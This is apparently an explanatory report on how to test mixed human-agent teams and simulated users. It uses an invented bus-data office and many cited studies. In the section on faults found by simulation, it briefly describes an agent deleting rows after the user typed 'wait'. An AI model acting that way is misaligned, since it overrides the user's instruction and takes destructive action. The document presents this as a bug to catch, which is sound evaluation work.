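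At least one planted error should be detectable only by comparing different parts of the job. For example, two depots' files could each be correct but use different definitions of "late". The test can also include a conflict like the one in the sepsis task. If the council wants the report by noon and one depot's data will arrive at two o'clock, the team has to either deliver it late or leave out that depot's data. Both choices are defensible, so evaluators should record whether a person made the choice or the agent made it without anyone noticing.

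In one session, the agent should stop halfway through a file without warning. The researchers should then measure how long people take to find out what it had finished, and whether the final file is correct. In another session, a substitute should take over from one of the people. Teams without an agent should face an equivalent interruption, because any team slows down when it loses a member.

The five-week study of student teams suggests that one afternoon is too short for the whole test. Four or five sessions with new material would show whether an early gain lasts. In the final session, each team should work with an agent it has not used before, to show how much of what people have learned carries over.

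### What to measure besides the score

| Measure | How to get it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Wrong agent work accepted and right work rejected, on the separate files | The overall acceptance rate |
| Errors caught | Planted source errors missing from the final report, and who removed them | Errors that nobody planted, so an outside expert should also check |
| Time | Minutes of work per person, and hours until the report is ready | Treating the two as the same |
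| Effort | A short rating straight after each session | People forgetting a hard session by the end of the week |
| Understanding | Questions about the data and method, answered without the agent | Good questions that only test the agent's wording |
| Skill | An unassisted task before the first session and after the last | Using the same task twice |
| Relations | Private ratings of the other people, and how often people answer each other | An average that hides one excluded member |
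| Explanation | Each person separately explains the main choices and what would change the conclusion | A fluent repetition of the agent's argument |

Time is hard to measure in a mixed team. METR found its time records unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If Priya starts the agent at nine, works on something else and spends ten minutes checking the result at noon, the file took about three hours to finish but only ten minutes of her attention. The office may care about both figures, for different reasons.

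The test should also report results for people and agents separately. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and agents chose routes and had reason to avoid congestion. Mixed groups did better overall than all-agent groups, but in one condition people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80. In an office, the person could easily be the one who spends longer, for example if an agent finishes a task in five minutes and the person takes two hours to check it. Averaging the two times would hide the person's workload.

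The researchers can find out who can explain the decision by asking each person why the report measures delay per bus and whether the headline would still hold if delay were measured per passenger. An expert who has not seen the conversation then compares the answers with the data and the log. If only Priya can answer, Jonas is not ready to appear before the council.

### Whether the people are worth including

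Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, argue that researchers should study scientists and agents together as one system. In most of the scientific agents they reviewed, people only set the goal and check or approve the work. They describe the value of a team with a simple formula:

U = CA − CD

The collaboration advantage (CA) is the team's score minus that of its best member. The collaboration disadvantage (CD) is the burden of working together, including messages and mental effort. In the invented example, the mixed team scores 84 and the agent alone scores 80, so CA is four points. If the office counts the people's extra time as a loss of six points, CD is six and U, which is CA minus CD, is −2, so the agent should work alone.

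The case studies show how people and agents can complement each other. In one, a specialist in complexity theory used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The model planned and drafted the paper, while the specialist noticed that earlier research was missing and corrected a false assumption in one step. But these are individual accounts of successful projects, with no comparison arms, so they can't show how often such teams succeed or whether a newer model would have needed the correction.

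In a small experiment, Emami and colleagues also gave an agent built on GPT-5-mini ten research tasks and a way to ask a person for help. When encouraged to use it, the agent asked one question. When required to ask a question before every action, it asked 92, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the option. However, no person answered. The agent received only an automatic message to carry on, so it had the disadvantages of asking without the benefit of an answer.

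A serious objection to mixed teams is that agents will soon do better alone. Emami and colleagues accept that the drawbacks of collaboration are likely to outweigh its benefits where software can check the result automatically. This is often possible in mathematics, and Paliskara and colleagues mention that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

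Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, want developers to build human-agent systems before fully autonomous ones, but they too expect the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improves. Their formula makes it possible to see when:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a successful result, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of the people's work and C_e is the cost of errors. Suppose a good report is worth 100, a bad one does 100 of damage, and involving people costs 10:

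| | Success rate | People's cost | Average error cost | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, current model | 90% | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Mixed team, current model | 97% | 10 | 3 | 84 |
| Agent alone, better model | 97% | 0 | 3 | 94 |
| Mixed team, better model | 99% | 10 | 1 | 88 |

With the better model, the people still prevent errors, but not enough to justify their cost. The mixed team comes out ahead again if a bad report does more than 400 of damage, four times what a good one is worth. An error in a medical decision or a report to the council may do that much damage, but one in a weekly internal chart hardly would. The objection therefore holds for only some work, and the agent-only arm shows which. An office that leaves that arm out could keep paying for a mixed team long after it stops being worth the money.

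Full comparisons take a lot of resources, and Emami and colleagues accept that the gain from a mixed team has to justify the effort of measuring it. They recommend starting with questionnaires, logs and small tests of single skills, and running a full comparison only if these look promising. They also suggest counting how much people change the agent's drafts, as an easy way to estimate the effort involved. This count is ambiguous on its own, because few changes may mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it.

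### How many teams a test needs

People in the same team influence each other. If the agent annoys Priya, Jonas will hear about it, so their two ratings give less information than ratings from two strangers. The formula for the equivalent number of independent people is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the size of each team and ρ is the correlation within teams. At ρ = 0, teammates are no more alike than strangers, and at ρ = 1 they all give the same answer. For 90 people in 30 teams of three with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 90 ÷ 1.6, or about 56. The same 90 people would count as about 69 in pairs but only 36 in teams of six, so adding teams helps more than making them larger.

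An experiment with 56 people split between two arms would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, but many of the effects described in earlier sections were between 0.2 and 0.4. Detecting a difference of 0.3 as reliably would take about 93 teams of three in each arm. These figures apply to outcomes measured for each person, such as effort or understanding. Each team's report gets one score, so 30 teams provide only 30 scores, regardless of team size.

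A crossover design needs fewer teams. Each team works both with and without the agent, in random order, and its two scores are compared. If a team's two scores correlate at 0.6, 30 teams tested this way give as precise a comparison as 150 teams split between two arms. Luo and colleagues used this approach with individual programmers. However, people may learn something from the agent and use it when working without one, which makes the difference look smaller. Each session also needs new tasks.

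Running the agent more times does not make up for having few people. The extra runs give a better estimate of how the agent performs alone, but no more information about how Priya responds to it. If all the teams use the same model, the test also provides little evidence about other models, even with hundreds of people.

### When the model changes before the results appear

Luo and colleagues used the models available in July 2025, and suppliers had released several newer generations by the time the results were presented at a conference in 2026. The researchers acknowledge that agents alone may become able to solve tasks that once needed a person. The studies of all-agent teams show that readers cannot predict in which direction a newer model will change a result.

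The office should ask the supplier to keep one version available for the whole test. If the model has to change partway through, every team with an agent should switch on the same day, and the analysis should treat the sessions before and after the switch as separate periods. The researchers should publish the version, the dates and the agent's instructions.

If the office keeps the tasks, answers and scoring rules secret, it can reuse them when a new version of the model arrives, and it can repeat the agent-only arm overnight. If the new agent gets about the same score and makes the same kinds of error, the earlier result is a reasonable guide until there is time for a new test with people. If the score jumps or the errors appear in a different part of the work, the office needs a few new sessions with people. It can also save the files with planted errors and show them unchanged to new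 staff, which measures how well people check work separately from the agent's latest abilities.

### A test plan for one team

Most offices don't have 30 teams, but the transport office only needs to know about its own team, so it can randomly assign files instead of teams to the different conditions. The result will apply to Priya, Jonas and Amina, not to people in general.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
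| Work | 78 short files from another city's buses, six a week for 13 weeks. An outside colleague knows the answers. |
| Scored files | 60 files with planted errors in the records. A computer assigns 20 to usual practice, 20 to people with the same time and tools, and 20 to the mixed team. |
| Agent alone | All 60 scored files, five runs each, with the same model version |
| Reliance files | 10 files with 20 pieces of agent work each. In total, 40 pieces are wrong and 160 are right. |
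| Breakdown | The agent stops halfway through two further files |
| New partner | Six files with a different agent in the last week, to show how much retraining an update would need |
| Skill | A short task for each person alone, before and after the 13 weeks |
| Scoring | An expert scores each report out of 100 without knowing who or what produced it |

If scores vary by about 10 points from file to file, the margin of error for a difference between two sets of 20 files is a little over six points. A true lead of nine points would show up about 80% of the time. The comparison with the agent alone can be more precise because it uses the same files. The office writes down these conditions before the first session:

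| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent help the people? | The mixed team leads people with the same time and tools by at least seven points | No lead: keep the checklist and drop the agent |
| Do the people help the agent? | The mixed team leads the agent alone by at least four points | No lead: let the agent do the analysis, with one person to check and release it |
| Do people catch its errors? | They accept at most 10 of the 40 wrong pieces | They accept more than 10 |
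| Do they accept good work? | They reject at most 16 of the 160 right pieces | They reject more than 16 |
| Can they take over? | Both interrupted files are correct and take no more than twice the usual time | Either file is wrong or late |
| Can they explain the result? | Jonas and one other person can defend the main choices without the agent | Jonas cannot, or nobody else can |
| Do they keep their skills? | No one's unassisted score falls by more than 10 points | Someone's score falls further, and a second task confirms it |
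| Do they still work well together? | Nobody reports finding it harder to object or to get an answer from a colleague | Somebody does, and a private conversation confirms it |

If either of the first two results falls between pass and fail, the office runs 20 more files in each condition and then decides. If the mixed team fails on either of those questions, it should not continue in its present form. If it fails on any of the others, the office provides more training or changes the rules, then tests that point again. A coding team can use the same plan with old bug reports in place of bus files and hidden software tests in place of the known answers.

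## Using simulated people in place of real ones

The transport office's test would take 13 weeks of Priya's, Jonas's and Amina's time. A language model playing Priya could get through the same files overnight and repeat the test the next night with a different agent. Researchers call such a model a simulated user. Developers use simulated users to train agents, as described earlier, and to test them.

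The main attraction of simulated people is that they cost less than real ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid 530 people £12 an hour to compare chat models for an average of 52 minutes each, or about £5,500 in pay alone. Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat, because they start every run with no memory of the last one. These advantages are useful only if the results also hold for real people.

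### How to build a simulated user

In the simplest version, a developer gives a language model written instructions about whom to play. For Priya they might look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a correct average delay for last year |
| Private information | A blank arrival time can mean a cancelled bus. Mention this only if the agent asks. |
| Persona | Ten years with the bus records, writes short messages, dislikes needless questions |
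| Stopping rule | Stop when you accept the file, when you give up, or after 20 messages |

Software passes each of the agent's messages to the model, which replies as Priya until a stopping rule applies.

The rule for when a simulated person ends a conversation can make a test less realistic. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer reveals information gradually and stops once it has achieved its assigned goal. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that such a customer can't decide it no longer wants what it came for. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain hospital discharge to simulated patients, varies the patients' personality, education, health literacy and memory of their medical history. But although a real patient might leave after two turns, a conversation in this test must last at least ten to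 count as properly complete.

Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on messages from real users. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, compared prompting with fine-tuning for simulating people who use a search system. They trained a classifier to tell real sessions from simulated ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored at least 0.85 with every prompt they tried, but 0.45 with fine-tuning. The prompted users also made the search system look better than it was, because they got a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found nothing relevant.

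### Success rates and rankings

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one, 14 points higher than with people. The people were also playing assigned roles, so the gap could be different for customers with real requests of their own.

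Simulated users can give an average success rate close to the real one because their errors cancel out. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks on which an agent's success with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With people in the United States, the average was close, at 45.2%. But with these people the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

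Some of that mismatch is probably chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of five runs each, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Their comparison on the full set of retail tasks avoids this problem. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who upgraded the simulated user along with the agent could easily mistake such a gain for an improvement in the agent.

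An office could still use simulated users to choose the best agent if they added the same 14 points to every agent's score. Neither study can show whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as people do, because each tested only one agent with people. The closest evidence is about chat models. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants, using the person's profile, and rank the same four models. The simulated users' overall order matched the human one when they held their own conversations, but they swapped the top two models when they only judged conversations.

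In both versions, the models' overall scores from simulated and real users had a correlation of at least 0.98. Simulated users can therefore rank the wrong model first despite a near-perfect correlation, if the leading models are close. Predictions for individuals were much worse. Simulated users picked the favourite model of the person they were simulating 32% or 40% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 25% for guessing. So a simulation might help a supplier choose a model for thousands of customers, but it is a poor way to predict which model a particular customer would prefer.

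### Typical faults

Simulated customers can be more patient than real ones. Chen studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a model was given the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. The simulated messages matched those of eventual buyers well, but customers who never bought showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and only 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that the customer could lose interest barely helped, because it made the simulated buyers too reluctant.

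Simulated people are more compliant than real ones, so tests that use them favour pushy agents. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. In the bus project, such a test would favour an agent that asks Priya twelve questions about one file, because the simulated Priya would answer all twelve, while the real one might stop replying after three.

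Simulated users tend to communicate more clearly than real ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. One person needed eight turns to return an air purifier because they gave details only when the agent asked, while GPT-4o did the same task in three. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise found that simulated users write more readable messages than real ones and are more easily satisfied.

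Simulated users who communicate clearly also change which failures a developer sees. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people, which usually came from the user, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer working only from simulations would have little reason to make the agent better at noticing misunderstandings.

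Simulated people can be too agreeable. Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade how much users flattered the assistant or agreed without good reason. Simulated users averaged 3.4 out of 10, compared with 1.2 for real users. Counsellors who practised with simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) noticed that most of the patients seemed motivated and ready to change.

Prompting simulated people to be less agreeable can exaggerate the behavior requested. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), one trainee described a patient designed to resist advice as stuck "in a loop" of refusal. Zhou and colleagues prompted a simulated user to disclose information gradually and express uncertainty and frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the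 human rate of 6%. Overall, the simulated user became less like real people.

**Simulated people are too alike.** In Kirk and colleagues' study, real users varied much more than their simulated counterparts, especially when they talked about their emotional wellbeing. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reran 12 classic studies with simulated participants, found that the simulated answers bunched at the extremes while real people's answers did not. A single simulated user also represents some groups better than others. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulation's average error across levels of difficulty was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

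Using a more capable model doesn't reliably fix these faults, and neither does making the messages look human. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators comparing pairs of coding sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. This doesn't show that the simulated user would accept or reject the same code as the real one.

### Simulated teammates

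Team researchers call simulated people human digital twins. In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used the term for computational models that reproduce a person's responses, including passing states such as emotions and lasting traits such as a tendency to trust machines. They hoped to vary those traits at will, which nobody can do with real participants. They noted that a twin's answers to a trust questionnaire might conflict with its behaviour, such as whether it follows advice, and that a language model may not use a rating scale as people do. Their paper is mainly a research plan and doesn't establish that twins predict what people do.

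Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) introduced VirT-Lab in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*. Users of the platform describe a team in ordinary language and watch a simulation of it move around a two-dimensional map. To test it, they imitated an experiment in which teams of three people had searched a virtual building for 35 victims. After 20 runs, the simulated members answered an adapted version of the survey the people had taken, and rated their teams lower than the people had on all six measures, including coordination and leadership.

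The gap was smallest for trust, but this is weak evidence that the platform reproduces trust. The researchers had set up the simulated members using the real participants' average scores, and had instructed them to trust their teammates highly in ten runs and little in the other ten. In a separate test, the researchers stopped the simulated members from communicating. The team still rescued everyone, taking 718 steps compared with 731 when its members could communicate. This makes the simulated team poorly suited to studying communication, at least on a task this simple.

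Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), including several of the researchers behind the digital twins, then compared simulations with people directly in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations and recruited 290 people, 58 for each of five scenarios. The person and the agent had partly conflicting goals, so these were not quite mixed teams. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the agent had a reason to hide something.

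The researchers varied the agent's warmth, expertise, adaptability, theory of mind, and transparency, which here meant showing some of its reasoning. They gave the simulated users high or low levels of extraversion and agreeableness, and measured these traits in the real people with a questionnaire.

| Scenario | Main effects with simulated users | Main effects with people |
|---|---|---|
| Two job negotiations | Personality mattered most, and the agent's attributes mattered little | Transparency mattered most, and personality mattered less |
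| Selling a product that may not suit the customer | Transparency lowered ratings of truthfulness and of what the customer learned | Transparency raised both ratings |
| Arranging a professional introduction despite mismatched interests | Mostly weak or moderate | Transparency raised a language model's rating of goal achievement but lowered people's own |
| Playing down travel restrictions to avoid panic | Transparency, adaptability and theory of mind improved communication | Transparency improved communication and goal achievement |

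Only the travel scenario matched reasonably well, and even there extraversion had negative effects that did not appear in the simulation. In the sales scenario, a language model produced the ratings in the table, but the customers found the transparent agent less truthful. Replacing people as judges can therefore mislead even when real people take part in the conversation.

The difference in how personality affected real and simulated users is less certain. Only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, compared with half of the simulated users, so the study had little chance of detecting that trait's effect in people. The analysis also estimated the size of effects without testing their statistical significance, and GPT-4o played all the simulated users. Still, a developer who had seen only the simulated negotiations would have concluded that showing the agent's reasoning hardly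 matters.

### Why trust is especially hard to simulate

Trust involves risk, but a language model simulating a person has nothing to lose if the agent makes a mistake. Jonas has to face the council if the headline is false, while a simulated Jonas only has a line in its instructions about how embarrassing that would be.

A model doesn't get tired either. It can read the fortieth file as closely as the first, while Priya may be skimming by Thursday afternoon. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that twins might answer repeated questionnaires more consistently than people. Consistency helps with a questionnaire, but when the office tests how well people check an agent's work, it also needs to measure the effect of their fatigue.

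The simulated person can also know too little or too much. If one model plays both Priya and the agent, both may take blank arrival times for errors, and the simulated Priya will approve a deletion that the real one would stop. On general knowledge, the simulated person may instead know more than the real one. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had agreed or disagreed with a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one.

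Real users objected 20.5% of the time when the assistant disagreed with them and 8.2% of the time when it agreed. A simulated user built on GPT-6 Luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reactions depended mainly on whether another model judged the assistant to be right. When the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken belief, real users objected 12% of the time and the simulated one 58%, sometimes correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. A test with such a simulated user would make over-reliance look rarer than it is.

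No single correction would work for all simulated users, because models differ. Simulated users built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much as people did, but objected far too often overall. Huang therefore recommends checking each simulated user separately.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with 50 people from an earlier experiment, who had read the beginning of an AI answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. On college mathematics, the people relied on the AI answer 90% of the time when its wording sounded certain and 15% when it sounded unsure. A simulated user built on the small model Phi 3.5 relied on it 95% and 83% of the time, respectively. Another model never relied on it.

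Even the best model missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 points across 15 conditions. Predicting the overall human average for every condition would have missed by 27.2 points, which is not much worse. Wang and Hu used open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters. Current models may do better, but that needs to be checked.

### Checking a stand-in

Suppose the office wants to use a simulated analyst to choose among three agents. It could check the stand-in like this:

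1. **Write down the claim.** "Agent A produces more correct files than agent B" needs different evidence from "staff will notice agent A's errors".
2. **Collect a small human sample.** Twelve analysts could each clean four files with each agent, some easy and some hard, which gives 48 conversations per agent. If the office adjusts the simulated user to resemble people, it should use other people's conversations for that, as Zhou and colleagues advise.
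3. **Compare behaviour.** Give the model a real conversation up to a certain point and compare its next message with the person's, as Chen and Huang did. Count how often each gives up, volunteers information, accepts wrong work and rejects right work. The changes matter as well as the averages: if people object more when the agent sounds unsure, the simulated user should too.
4. **Compare outcomes.** Do this separately for easy and hard files and for experienced and new staff, so that opposite errors can't cancel out.
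5. **Compare the ranking of the agents.** Look at the order itself, since a high correlation can hide a change at the top.
6. **Limit the claim to what matched.** A check with experienced analysts cleaning bus records doesn't cover new staff or report writing. Repeat it when the model behind the simulated user changes.

Here are some invented results for the fifth step:

| Agent | Correct files with simulated users | Correct files with people |
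|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 65% |
| B | 80% | 72% |
| C | 55% | 40% |

Agent A drops from first place to second, perhaps because it asks many questions, which simulated users answer patiently. But with 48 conversations per agent, the margin of error for a difference between two agents is about 19 points, even if the conversations are independent. The office can conclude that C is worst with people too, but not whether A or B is better. Finding out would take nearly 700 conversations per agent if the true difference is seven points. Unless that difference is worth the expense, the office should treat A and B as tied and choose on other grounds, such as price.

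### Uses that don't need this check

Simulated users are most dependable for finding faults that anyone can confirm afterwards. If the simulated Priya types "wait" and the agent deletes the rows anyway, the agent has a bug, whether or not the real Priya would have typed it at that moment. The developer can replay the conversation, fix the agent and replay it again. The developer could also run five hundred simulated conversations overnight, including some with contradictory instructions, misspelt depot names or a deadline that changes halfway through.

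The number of failures in those 500 conversations doesn't show how often the agent will fail with people. Finding no failures is also weaker evidence than finding one. If the simulated users always explain themselves clearly, the agent may never get the vague request that would confuse it.

Researchers also use simulated people to improve their materials. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading the reasoning of simulated participants to find questions that people might misinterpret, before any real participant sees them. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 participants tried a tool for practising research interviews on simulated people. The simulated people's answers were plausible, but some were so cooperative and complete that they hid faults in the questions. The office could try its test questions on a simulated Jonas and rewrite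 any that the simulation misinterprets, but a plausible answer wouldn't prove that a question is clear.

Screening with simulated users is also reasonable, as long as real people test whatever passes. If the office has ten versions of the agent's instructions and time to try three with Priya, simulated users can help it choose the three. The office may discard a good version by mistake, but it won't adopt a bad one based on simulation alone.
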